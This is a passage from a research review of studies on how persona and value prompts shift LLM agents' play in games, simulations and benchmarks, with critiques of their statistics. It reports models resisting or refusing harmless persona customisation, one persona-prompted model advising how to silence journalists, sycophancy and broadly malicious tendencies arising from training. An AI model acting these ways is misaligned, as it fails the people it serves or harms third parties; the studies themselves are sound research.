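*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over 15 rounds against a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt asked for natural conversation but did not say how to play. In each round, both players said something and then secretly chose to split or steal, with the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The agents ran on four small open models: Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B. Their 20 personas were short biographies in European Portuguese, such as a psychology student who forgives easily and a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit.

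Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, almost regardless of persona. The two Gemma models varied more, and in some sessions they responded to a steal by stealing for the rest of the game. Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently, while self-interested ones stole more often. Mutual splitting was least common in a group the researchers call analytical.

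These differences between personas are only suggestive. The 160 sessions include only two for each combination of model and persona, and those two used different settings for the randomness of the model's output. One early steal can affect the rest of a session, so its 15 rounds aren't independent observations. Grouping the personas provides more data, but the analytical group has only two members, an emotionally detached woman and a man who loves risk. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the personas by personality, and its "principled" group includes a woman who trains to win and always wants to be ahead.

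A bigger problem is that the opponent, GPT-4.1 mini, had no set policy, so it may have produced much of the cooperation itself, as Leon and colleagues acknowledge. One of the personas, Hugo, retaliates if betrayed, but he has little to retaliate for if his partner seldom steals. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about which personas steal first, but much less about how they would respond to a partner that steals. Ministral 3 also often announced its decision at the end of its speech, so the opponent could respond to a choice that should have been secret.

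Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will systems of LLM agents cooperate*, studied which dispositions do well in a whole population of players. They applied evolutionary game theory to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with aggressive, cooperative and neutral dispositions. In this kind of analysis, strategies that score well against the current population become more common, so a disposition's success depends on who else is playing. According to Leon and colleagues' summary, GPT-4o favoured aggressive agents more than Claude did, while the two models performed similarly with the other dispositions. The same word, "aggressive", can therefore lead to strategies of different strength in different models.

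### Taking or passing a growing pot

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns with a shared pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, the player can either pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot, which leaves 25% for the other player. If the players pass on all six turns, each gets nothing in one version of the game and 140 points in the other.

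A purely self-interested player should take at once. The last player gets 180 points by taking, which is more than they would get by passing under either ending. The player before them, foreseeing this, should take 150 points rather than be left with 60. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player should take 30 points on the first turn. Yet if both players keep passing in the equal-split version, each gets 140.

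Each prompt included the six choices described earlier, taken from a real participant. It also gave the participant's social value orientation, a score for how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome relative to their own, and a label for that score. It then stated that the agent must act accordingly in other tasks. Ordinary value prompts seldom include such an order, which may have strengthened the effect. The eight models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B, all with their reasoning mode turned off. The models did not play a live opponent. Instead, at each of the six turns, the prompt stated that both players had passed so far and asked for the model's choice.

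More cooperative profiles generally made the agents more willing to pass. The curves that the researchers fitted to all eight models together imply that, on the third turn of the equal-split version, an agent with a score of 8 (individualistic) chooses to take rather than pass about 70% of the time, compared with about 35% for an agent with a score of 37 (cooperative). Both scores were common among the human participants. On the fourth turn of the version that ends with nothing, the same difference in scores lowers the rate of taking only from 64% to 58%.

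The curves also show how differences accumulate over several moves. In the equal-split version, the individualistic agent passes on the first turn 74% of the time and the cooperative one 88%. If both players in a game followed the same curve, two individualists would reach the equal split in fewer than 1% of games, compared with about 10% for two cooperators. This is a rough calculation, because the curves average over eight quite different models and no two agents played each other.

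The profiles also brought the models closer to people, cutting the average error in predicting how often people take by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the equal-split version. However, in the version that ends with nothing, flipping a coin at every turn would still have matched people better than all but two of the models did. The best match in the equal-split version came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which had less than a 23% chance of passing the comprehension test the human participants took. A close match with human averages therefore doesn't show that a model has understood the game.

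### Risk personas in a race

Pham and colleagues' race has a similar conflict between speed and restraint. In each round, a company develops its AI either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earns it more in that round. The companies cannot predict when the race will end, and the leader at that point wins 100 points. But the leader may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that rises with the share of rounds it played unsafely. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race.

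The experimenters gave the companies' executives six levels of risk persona, from most cautious to most risk-seeking, based on a scale of gambles that economists use. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 61.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 81.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The increases for the three other models with results for all six levels fell within this range. These are among the largest effects of any persona on play in a game.

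Telling which of two extreme personas changed a model's behaviour requires a baseline without a persona. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5.4 nano without a persona played unsafely 84% of the time when it was in the lead. The two most cautious personas reduced this to 3%, while the two most risk-seeking ones raised it to 99%. For GPT-5-nano, the risk-seeking personas had the larger effect. When in the lead, it played unsafely 20% of the time without a persona, 6% with the cautious ones and 63% with the risk-seeking ones.

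The personas also made the agents play unlike people. Before playing a two-player version of the race, 341 human participants chose between real gambles, and their choices barely correlated with how they later played (−0.015). Average rates of unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% from the most cautious group to the boldest. A researcher who used these personas to simulate cautious and bold people would find a large difference that is absent from the human data.

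Part of a prompt's effect in a race can come from feedback between the players. Pham and colleagues tested this by changing how they presented the game, not by using personas. In one test, they gave Qwen2.5 7B a card listing the immediate consequences of each move. Only 3.3% of first-round decisions changed, but over whole races the rate of unsafe play was 60.8% with the card and 52.0% without it. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

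A second test presented the same game with different stories. Matched races always began with the same moves, then diverged by up to 34 percentage points. When the model made single decisions from saved positions, so that no answer could affect a later one, the largest difference was 16.7 points. The two figures are not directly comparable, and the model was poor at keeping track of the race, so they are weak evidence about strategy. But they suggest that an experiment measuring only the first move could miss much of a prompt's eventual effect.

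Feedback also makes the later rounds hard to interpret, because the experimenters assigned the agents' personas but the agents' own moves determined their positions. With cautious personas, GPT-5-nano played unsafely less often when it was ahead than when it was behind. With risk-seeking personas, it played unsafely more often when it was ahead (63%) than when it was in last place (50%). Unsafe companies move faster, so those that often play unsafely are more likely to be in front, and the higher rate among leaders doesn't show that leading made them play unsafely.

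### Four roles in one decision

A prompt can also change what a group does. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, simulated environmental policy with an industrialist, a government, an activist and a group of citizens. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly, without seeing the others' choices. The same model played all four roles, in 53 scenarios with five runs each.

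The outcome was whether the four agents' choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The four environmentally friendly choices formed an equilibrium in 41 scenarios, and the four harmful choices did in the other 12. The industrialist persona ran a large manufacturer and preferred profit, but worried that scandals could bring harsh regulation. Without personas, the agents were simply players in a strategic game. The table shows how often the group reached an equilibrium when the agents could see all the payoffs.

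| Model | Harmful scenarios, personas | Harmful scenarios, no personas | Green scenarios, personas | Green scenarios, no personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 65% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 90% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas stop agents from following their incentives. The results for Qwen in the harmful scenarios fit this, but the prompt without personas also told agents to choose an action based on the payoffs. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing the personas from the effect of adding that instruction.

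The green scenarios are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If agents without personas followed their incentives, they should have reached the equilibrium there too, but three of the four models reached it much less often than they did with personas. The role descriptions may have helped the agents coordinate on the green choices, whatever the payoffs were.

The group measure can also make individual agents look less responsive to payoffs than they are. All four choices must fit the equilibrium, so if each agent independently made the fitting choice half the time, the group would reach it in only about 6% of runs. In the harmful scenarios, the activist alone can prevent the equilibrium by campaigning, and its persona included a warning that silence risks losing momentum. In one of the published examples, an industrialist with a persona chose to pollute and cited the higher payoffs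 in its explanation. The 0% in the table therefore shows that the four agents never reached the harmful equilibrium together, but not that every agent ignored its incentives.

### Values in a community of agents

The simulation in *Human Values Matter* ran for much longer and started with 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o in the main experiments. Each day, the agents chose where to work, exchanged messages and decided whether to take actions such as exploring, giving away resources or attacking someone. They had to consume a fixed amount every day to survive. The workers at a factory shared its output equally, and a factory with few workers ran well below capacity, so the agents needed one another but also competed for the best workplaces.

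The researchers used text in the agents' context to strengthen or remove one of Schwartz's ten values at a time. The main outcome was the average population over the simulation, relative to its starting size. When they removed benevolence or security from every resident, the community quickly collapsed. Strengthening either value made it more stable, while strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low. Removing tradition led to a brief boom, and strengthening or removing conformity made almost no difference.

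The outcome also depended on how many residents had the changed value, but not proportionally. Removing benevolence from about a quarter of the residents abruptly changed the outcome, while strengthening power had a comparable effect at about three quarters. The researchers explain such jumps with two population sizes estimated from the simulations. The larger is a stable size to which the community tends to return, and the smaller is a tipping point below which it tends to die out. The distance between them fell from 19 residents with unchanged values to 5.4 without benevolence, so a much smaller loss could start a collapse.

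Individual behaviour also changed, though not always in the way the value's name would suggest. GPT-5 was used to count seven kinds of behaviour in the logs. Betrayal was much more common when the experimenters strengthened power (a correlation of 0.87), but cooperation also increased (0.67). Cooperation may have increased because ambitious residents need allies. In one message, a resident invited another to join an attack. Strengthening benevolence was correlated with more sycophancy (0.79). Testing one benevolent agent alone might reveal the sycophancy, but it could not show how benevolence affects a community's survival.

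These results come from one demanding environment, where scarcity makes cooperation unusually important. All the residents ran on GPT-4o, so a prompt that this model follows closely could move the whole population in the same direction, which might not happen in a community of different models. Tests with a Mistral model produced similar overall patterns, but the researchers warn that the thresholds for collapse depend on the model. GPT-5 may also share some of GPT-4o's biases about what counts as betrayal or cooperation, which would affect its counts.

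### Naming a move and naming a value

Some of these prompts leave the agent much less to work out than others. In the race, the personas describe an attitude to risk and the two moves are called Safe and Unsafe, so an agent can choose the matching word without considering what its rivals will do. Pham and colleagues themselves interpret the risk persona as an instruction about how to play, not as evidence that the model has a stable preference. They also wrote personas for executives who believe in mutual restraint or in winning at their rivals' expense. These are closer to values, but the paper reports no results for them.

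Yet agents don't always make the move that a prompt names. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) tested six older models, including DeepSeek-Chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, on 480 positions from the board game Ludo. The personas were close to behavioural rules. For example, the aggressive player had to capture opposing pieces whenever possible, and the cautious one had to prioritise safe squares. The models faced no live opponent and chose one move in each position. Most scores were between 0.3 and 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that behaviour shifted fully to match the persona.

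Some personas had the opposite of their intended effect. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose between capturing a piece and moving to a safe square, the cautious persona raised its capture rate from 66% to 88%. The aggressive persona raised Qwen-Plus's capture rate from 20% to 93% when the alternative was bringing a piece home, but lowered it from 42% to 15% when the alternative was a safe square. DeepSeek-Chat always captured instead of bringing a piece home, even with a persona that explicitly prioritised finishing.

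The models may have failed because they couldn't tell which move the prompt asked for. Jain and Kumar gave them the positions as lists of numbers and did not list the legal moves, so a model had to calculate where each piece would land before it could recognize a capture. Qwen2.5 7B chose an illegal move about 40% of the time. But this can't fully explain DeepSeek-Chat's failure, because it almost never made an illegal move. It consistently chose captures, which suggests a habit that the persona did not override.

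A further test in the same study varied only the agent's history with its opponent. Each model saw the same board positions twice, once with no earlier conflict and once with a history in which another player had captured one of the agent's pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its move in 33% of the pairs and DeepSeek-Chat in 20%, while the other four models changed theirs in 6% or fewer. An agent's treatment of an opponent can therefore depend on a sentence about the past as well as on its persona, even when neither changes which move is best.

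A value, unlike a rule that names a move, can call for different moves in different situations. In the Centipede Game, for example, more cooperative profiles made agents more likely to pass on every turn except the last turn of the version in which a final pass leaves both players with no points. On that turn, cooperative agents were slightly more likely to take than individualistic ones, at about 93% compared with 90%. An agent following a rule to keep passing would have lost all 240 points in the pot. The difference is small, and self-interest also favours taking on that turn, but the reversal is what one would expect if the agents were weighing the other player's outcome rather than matching the word "cooperative" to the more generous-looking move.

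## Does the same prompt have the same effect on different models?

Strong prompts tend to shift different models' behaviour in the same direction, but by very different amounts. In a game about the race to develop AI, bolder personas made both GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.6 Terra play less safely, but the effect on Terra was about twice as large. Developers often keep a system prompt when they move to a newer or cheaper model, which is only safe if the prompt has roughly the same effect on both.

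### Why models might respond differently

Companies train their models to follow system prompts, but not all in the same way. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, found many reports of successful customisation, but also reports that models enforce some stated rules more than others. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), agents predicted people's choices from their stated preferences, from data on their past choices, or from both. When the two sources conflicted, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 followed the stated preferences significantly more often than one running on GPT-5.4. The paper suggests that Anthropic's training puts more weight on stated goals, but this is a guess, because the models differ in many other ways and the experimenters could not vary the training.

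Companies also set rules about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the spec's guidelines, within limits OpenAI sets. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* also distinguishes between Anthropic, operators who build products on its models, and users of those products. A value prompt usually comes from the developer or operator, so it can change a model's defaults but not the company's firmest rules. For example, Anthropic forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, even while it plays another persona, according to a rule Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Rules can also differ between models from the same company, as *Claude's Constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models and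 notes that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

Finally, training gives each model default habits, which a prompt may reinforce or counteract. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 1,280 situations that people had posted on Reddit. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies were mainly reassuring, compared with 46.2% of the human replies that Reddit users had favoured. A prompt for blunt advice would therefore have to change these models much more than a prompt for warmth. All three models shared this habit, so defaults can also make models from different companies respond alike.

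### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) describes what a prompt might be acting on. In the first stage of training, a network learns to continue text by or about all kinds of people and characters, which requires modelling what each would say. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and each reply that developers reward is evidence about what sort of character it is. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code that users didn't ask for can make it express a wish to harm people, since someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general.

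On this account, a system prompt supplies more evidence about the character. Marks and colleagues cite research that found patterns of network activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy. Both training data and system prompts can strengthen or weaken these patterns. A value prompt's effect should therefore depend on the Assistant character the model already has. A prompt about wanting power contradicts much of what a model has learned about how a helpful assistant behaves, and some companies may have trained their models to behave that way more firmly than others.

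Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character explains all of a model's behaviour. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator and every goal belongs to the character. In between, a simple mechanism might select which character the network plays.

In one of their experiments, they wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and one it usually avoids, then had the model continue the message. In one example, it wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it strongly favoured the preferred task, while the same model before post-training was close to even. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice, so they might also affect a prompted character.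 But the account doesn't predict how far a two-sentence prompt can outweigh a model's training, or which company's models it will change most.

### Seven personas on two models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, tested whether alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) limits what a persona can change. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a strongly aligned model and Amazon's Nova Lite as a weakly aligned one. They ran each model with no persona, with a persona high in one of the Big Five personality traits, or as a sceptic. The persona prompts were two or three sentences long. The extravert prompt, for example, described a bold persona that states opinions confidently.

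The two models did five tasks: solving maths problems, finding bugs in code, suggesting creative ideas, analysing arguments and responding to users who confidently stated something false. Each task had 20 items. Two extra conditions, which used worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, brought the number of conditions to nine. Testing both models on every item in every condition took 1,800 runs. The table shows how often each model agreed with the false claims.

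| Persona | Nova Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 50% | 15% |
| Neurotic | 45% | 20% |
| Open to new ideas | 45% | 15% |
| Conscientious | 40% | 15% |
| Agreeable | 35% | 15% |
| None | 30% | 15% |
| Sceptical | 5% | 15% |

The paper calls Claude's steady rate an alignment floor and recommends checking for one before customising a model. If the highest and lowest rates differ by less than 10 points, the model has a floor and is safe to customise. Nova's highest and lowest rates differed by 45 points.

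Much of that spread could be chance. Suppose the personas had no effect and Nova agreed with 35% of false claims in every condition, which is close to its actual average. A rate measured on 20 items would then have a standard deviation of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 20), or 10.7 points. The highest and lowest of seven such rates are typically 2.7 standard deviations apart, or 29 points, and would be at least 45 points apart in about 6% of experiments. Nova's six rates without the sceptic span only 20 points, less than the 28 that chance alone would typically produce.

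This calculation assumes that each condition used a fresh sample of items, but all of them used the same 20. If some claims fool the model every time, the rates will be more alike than the formula implies. The same few claims probably fooled Claude under almost every persona, since its rates differed by only 5 points when the formula predicts about 22. So 29 points is a rough guide and probably too high. Even so, a 10-point limit is too strict for a 20-item test, since a difference of three answers is enough to fail a model.

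The paper's statistics are also weaker than they look. Its p-values of 0.17 for the extravert and 0.046 for the sceptic come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests, which allow for a change in either direction, give about 0.33 and 0.09. The paper relies more on the finding that all five personality prompts raised Nova's rate, which it says would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). That would be correct if each persona had its own control run, but all five shared one. If that control happened to come out low, all five personas would appear to raise the rate. If the prompts had no effect, the control would still have the lowest rate of the six conditions about one time in six, or about 12% of the time if ties don't count.

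The sceptic persona had the largest effect on Nova, but the sceptic prompt told the model not to accept claims at face value, which is close to a behavioural rule for this task. The other prompts did not always produce the intended persona. On a short personality questionnaire, Nova's neuroticism score fell from 2 to 1 out of 5 under the prompt meant to raise it, and Claude refused to answer the questionnaire under the same prompt.

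The paper also concludes that persona effects don't transfer between models, because the rank correlation between the two models' effects was 0.006. It is based on 35 condition-task pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.34. Several pairs could not have shown transfer, since both models solved every maths problem regardless of persona. Noise also pulls a correlation towards zero, so the result would be close to zero even if the true effects were fairly similar.

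Comparing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Nova Lite also can't show that alignment strength explains the difference, because the models come from different companies and differ in training data, general ability and probably size. Claude may simply have had more of the factual knowledge needed to correct false claims. The experimenters had no separate measure of alignment strength. They could have tested their explanation on versions of one model with different amounts of alignment training, or on many models whose alignment they had measured independently.

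### Personality prompts and safety benchmarks

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero et al., 2025) tested similar prompts on more models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each system prompt was a list of adjectives, such as "extremely messy" and "extremely irresponsible" for low conscientiousness. The models then took standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and moral judgement.

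Extraversion lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which also supplied the false claims in *The Alignment Floor*, by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3 70B. The drop across all three models is evidence that a persona's effect can transfer, although the largest drop was about twice the smallest. It is stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.006, which suggests that effects can't transfer. Other traits had less consistent effects. High conscientiousness raised scores on questions about moral duties by 3.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.9 for Llama 3 70B, but slightly lowered them for Llama 4. High neuroticism lowered Llama 3 70B's score on everyday moral judgements by 10.5 points and had much less effect on GPT-4.1.

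Prompting for low conscientiousness lowered all three models' scores on the safety tests by 20 to 40 points. Their general knowledge scores also fell substantially, so the models may have been playing someone careless enough to get questions wrong. That explanation is harder to apply to a persona that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, which lowered everyday moral judgement scores by 26.4 points on GPT-4.1 and 22.0 on Llama 3 70B, but general knowledge scores by less than 3. Oddly, adding two traits removed most of the drop in general knowledge, which may mean that the results depend on the prompt's wording. Fitz and colleagues used only one style of prompt and acknowledge that small changes to it could matter.

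### Taking on a name without the values

A model can also take on a character's name without its values. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, using Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie as personas. One score measures how firmly the model speaks as the character, and the other, called value drift, measures how far its answers move towards harm. Both scores come from a set of 30 test items.

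In one test, GPT-4.1 was given a Voldemort persona by several methods and asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. When the persona came from examples in the conversation, the model introduced itself as Lord Voldemort but refused to answer. Given a two-sentence system prompt instead, it answered in character and recommended turning the public against the journalists. Across the combinations of model, persona and method, strong value drift occurred only alongside a firm identity, though many combinations produced a firm identity with little drift.

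Claude Haiku 4.5 differed sharply from the other two models. With a system prompt, its identity score was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Its score for identifying itself as Voldemort was 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. It rarely refused the identity questions, but it answered many of them as the ordinary assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training suppresses personas, though they didn't test this.

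Part of the gap may come from the scoring. One item asks the model to step out of any character and say what it really is, and the model loses points if it admits to being an AI. Anthropic's published rules require that admission when a user sincerely asks. If Claude Haiku 4.5's training included a similar rule, the model would lose points for following it.

Value drift is also a narrow measure, because five of its six components test for harmful or misaligned answers. Curie scored near zero even when a model adopted the persona deeply, and a prompt that made an agent more frugal or generous would probably score near zero too. The results therefore apply more to harmful characters than to value prompts in general. Berczi and colleagues describe the project as work in progress, and most combinations had only eight samples per question. The wording of the question also affected the score, which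 was 0.94 for a leading question about Voldemort's beliefs and 0.55 for an open one.

### How far current models follow a persona

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 recent models on 2,460 tasks. Each system prompt described a fictional person with hundreds of attributes, and each task tested one or more of those attributes without mentioning them. For example, a model with a vegan persona had to order dinner from a restaurant's website, and a program checked the order for animal products. Programs made about four fifths of the checks, and a model judged the rest. The table shows how often five of the models passed.

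| Model | All tasks | Motivational values | Sports interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.7% | 88.6% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.9% | 89.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.1% | 83.2% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.5% | 72.6% | 31.2% |

Across the models with scores by category, scores for values varied less (72.6% to 90.6%) than scores for sports (26.1% to 80.4%). When a developer changes models, a persona may therefore lose small personal details before it loses its main values.

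These differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers ran GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna three times on every task, and each model's pass rate on a given type of task had a standard deviation of at most 2 points. Sol scored higher than Luna in all 12 comparisons. But models with similar totals can fail on different tasks. Of the 1,086 tasks given to 18 models, GPT-6 Astra failed 166, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 89 of those. Some of this is variation between runs, but a team that switched between these two models could keep the same overall pass rate and still find that different parts of its persona had stopped working.

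The measured gap between models also depends on the test. *MatrAIx* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same personas and tasks, and found that Opus stayed in character in 91.5% of trials and GPT in 79.2%. The judge was Opus 4.8, which may have rated its own way of playing a persona more highly. The gap was smaller on *AgentPersonaBench*, where Opus scored 74.0% and GPT 71.4%. The two tests used different tasks as well as different scoring, so the judge may not fully explain why the gaps differ.

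When a prompt states a value openly and the model only has to argue for it, the direction of the effect is very consistent. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on dilemmas between opposing Schwartz values, such as a government's proposal to use mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. Each model answered neutrally, as someone who favours a given value, and as someone who opposes it. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the answers expressed the value most in the favourable role and least in the opposing one. On a six-point scale, the two roles differed by an average of 2.46 points.

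The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let a single value govern all their decisions. In all 20 cases, that value became the one the model expressed most. This was true even of power, which had ranked ninth and tenth without the instruction. GPT-4o scored written answers, so the results show what models will argue, not what an agent would do. Even in written answers, the strength of the effect can vary between models. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted models to accept or reject values at four levels of intensity and sorted the models into three groups, from weakly to strongly steerable.

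### How often the persona makes the difference

An agent can act in character because its persona matches what the model would have done without it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* by having six models play characters in 40 unfinished stories. At each important decision, the researchers removed the persona, kept the character's name and memories, and had the model decide again. Another model rated every action on a five-level scale, with giving way at one end and force, threats, theft or deception at the other.

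The characters acted within the range their personas allowed in 80% to 86% of decisions, but in about three quarters of decisions, the model without the persona also chose an action within that range. The persona led to an acceptable action that differed in strength from the model's default in only 7% of decisions for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and in 16% to 18% for the other five models. Gemini nevertheless had the third-highest score on *AgentPersonaBench*, at 82.7%. Its low figure in the stories is compatible with that score, because its default choices there already suited the personas 81% of the time.

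The figures of 7% to 18% are approximate measures of a persona's influence. Counting two different actions of equal strength as no change makes the influence look too small. So does removing the persona at only one decision, because the story already reflects what the character did with the persona in place. But a model may choose differently on a second attempt even with the same prompt, and some of that variation will count as the persona's effect. Later sections compare the shares of variance that studies attribute to the model and to the persona.

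### A safeguard or a limit on customisation

A model's resistance to a persona may protect people. Few users would want a customer-service agent that adopted Voldemort's views on journalists, and a developer who asks for a forceful negotiator would not want threats. Some models resist more than others. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models mildly questionable requests and told them to leave ethical considerations out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 openly objected but completed the task in 17% of cases, and rejected the instruction and withheld what was asked for in 8%, so counting only refusals would miss most of its resistance. For GPT-5, the figures were 5% and 16%. The other four models almost never did either.

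But the same resistance can block harmless customisation. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that training models to be helpful and harmless makes them less able to act as anything other than a polite, educated assistant, and that they often keep to this default when a user wants something else. Some evidence supports this. In *MatrAIx*, personas that were supposed to avoid storytelling, a harmless trait, were among the hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in three of five trials in surveys and on websites and in one of five in desktop programs. In *Personascope*, Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the Marie Curie persona only weakly, so it resisted a harmless persona as well as villains. And in *The Alignment Floor*, the sceptic persona did not reduce Claude's agreement with false claims, although that would have been an improvement.

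Fiction is a harder case, because a novelist may have good reasons to want a ruthless character. In *ANIMASK*, when a persona called for crossing a line, the character held back 20% of the time. *ANIMASK* concludes that the model limits how far a character will go. The 20% figure is weaker evidence for a special limit than it seems, because crossing a line is the top of the scale, so any mismatch there counts as holding back. When a persona called for the middle level, pressing a point, the character's action still differed in strength 14% of the time, usually by being more forceful. And in the cases where the persona called for crossing a line, the model did so 66% of the time even without the persona, so the stories themselves encouraged crossing it.

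The current Claude models' results on *AgentPersonaBench* suggest that resistance can be selective. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 acted on ordinary personal values about 90% of the time, without any reminder in the tasks. But these models are larger and newer than Claude Haiku 4.5, and the tasks did not involve playing villains. An experimenter could test whether resistance comes from a safeguard or a general limit by giving one model both harmful personas and harmless ones that differ just as much from its default, such as a blunt adviser or an unsentimental buyer. A general limit would weaken the effect of both kinds of persona, whereas a safeguard should block only the harmful ones.

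## How far does the effect depend on wording and on the story around the task?

Even on a single model, a persona that works in one task may fail in the next. One experiment kept the personas and changed the story around the task, as a developer does when moving an agent from sales to customer support. Another kept the game and changed the persona's layout, much as someone might by turning a system prompt into bullet points, which presumably leaves its meaning unchanged.

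### One investigation told as three stories

Wang and colleagues built three text games with the same structure. A student traces a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer looks for a fault in a company's computers, and a detective investigates a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game has six locations and four stages, which take the agent from the general type of problem to a final answer. At each turn, the agent chooses from a menu whether to read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source only once per stage, so it has to decide which kinds of evidence to rely on.

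The ten personas describe learning styles, not values. For example, one learns through conversation, one reads slowly but persists, and one makes quick guesses and tests them. Each description stayed the same in all three games, and the agent received a short reminder of it at every stage. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B played every game with every persona, in seven scenarios with three runs each, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

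All three models responded to the stories in much the same way. The table gives the share of each kind of action, as a range across the models. The remaining actions were moves.

| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 21–27% | 29–39% | 3–6% |
| Computer fault | 52–63% | 6–8% | 4–7% |
| Detective | 36–46% | 14–21% | 14–19% |

Because of these differences, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variance as the persona did. The two shares were closer for moving, and for Llama the persona accounted for slightly more of the variance than the story (25% against 21%).

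The personas still mattered within a story. In the computer story, they accounted for up to 64% of the variance, and a classifier identified the conversational persona in 90.5% of its sessions. The ratio of story to persona effects partly reflects the choice of conditions, since the three stories differ greatly and several of the personas resemble each other. The team also averaged repeated runs, which affects the shares of variance.

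It could make sense for agents to adapt to the story if, for example, documents are more useful for repairing computers than for tracing a disease. In the computer story, sessions with more reading were more successful (correlation about 0.34). In the medical story, where agents talked most, GPT-4o's sessions with more talking were less successful (−0.29), though Llama's were slightly more successful (0.18). Wang and colleagues conclude that most of these habits are not strategic, and that models learn them from texts in which doctors consult people and engineers read documentation. The correlations only weakly support this conclusion, because an agent that is making no progress may talk to more people as a result.

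The names of the actions don't seem to cause the habits. When the team replaced them with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, GPT-4o's share of talking in the medical story rose from 31% to 52%, although this comes from only seven sessions. The team also predicted that a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, would lead to more talking than the average of the other three, and it did (21.3% against 17.7%).

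### Measuring whether a persona carries over

An agent with one persona could talk more than agents with other personas in every story, even if all of them talk less in some stories. Wang and colleagues designed their consistency index to detect this kind of pattern. For each persona in each story, they average 16 measures of behaviour, such as the share of talking and the proportion of locations visited. They then subtract the average for all personas in that story and divide by the standard deviation.

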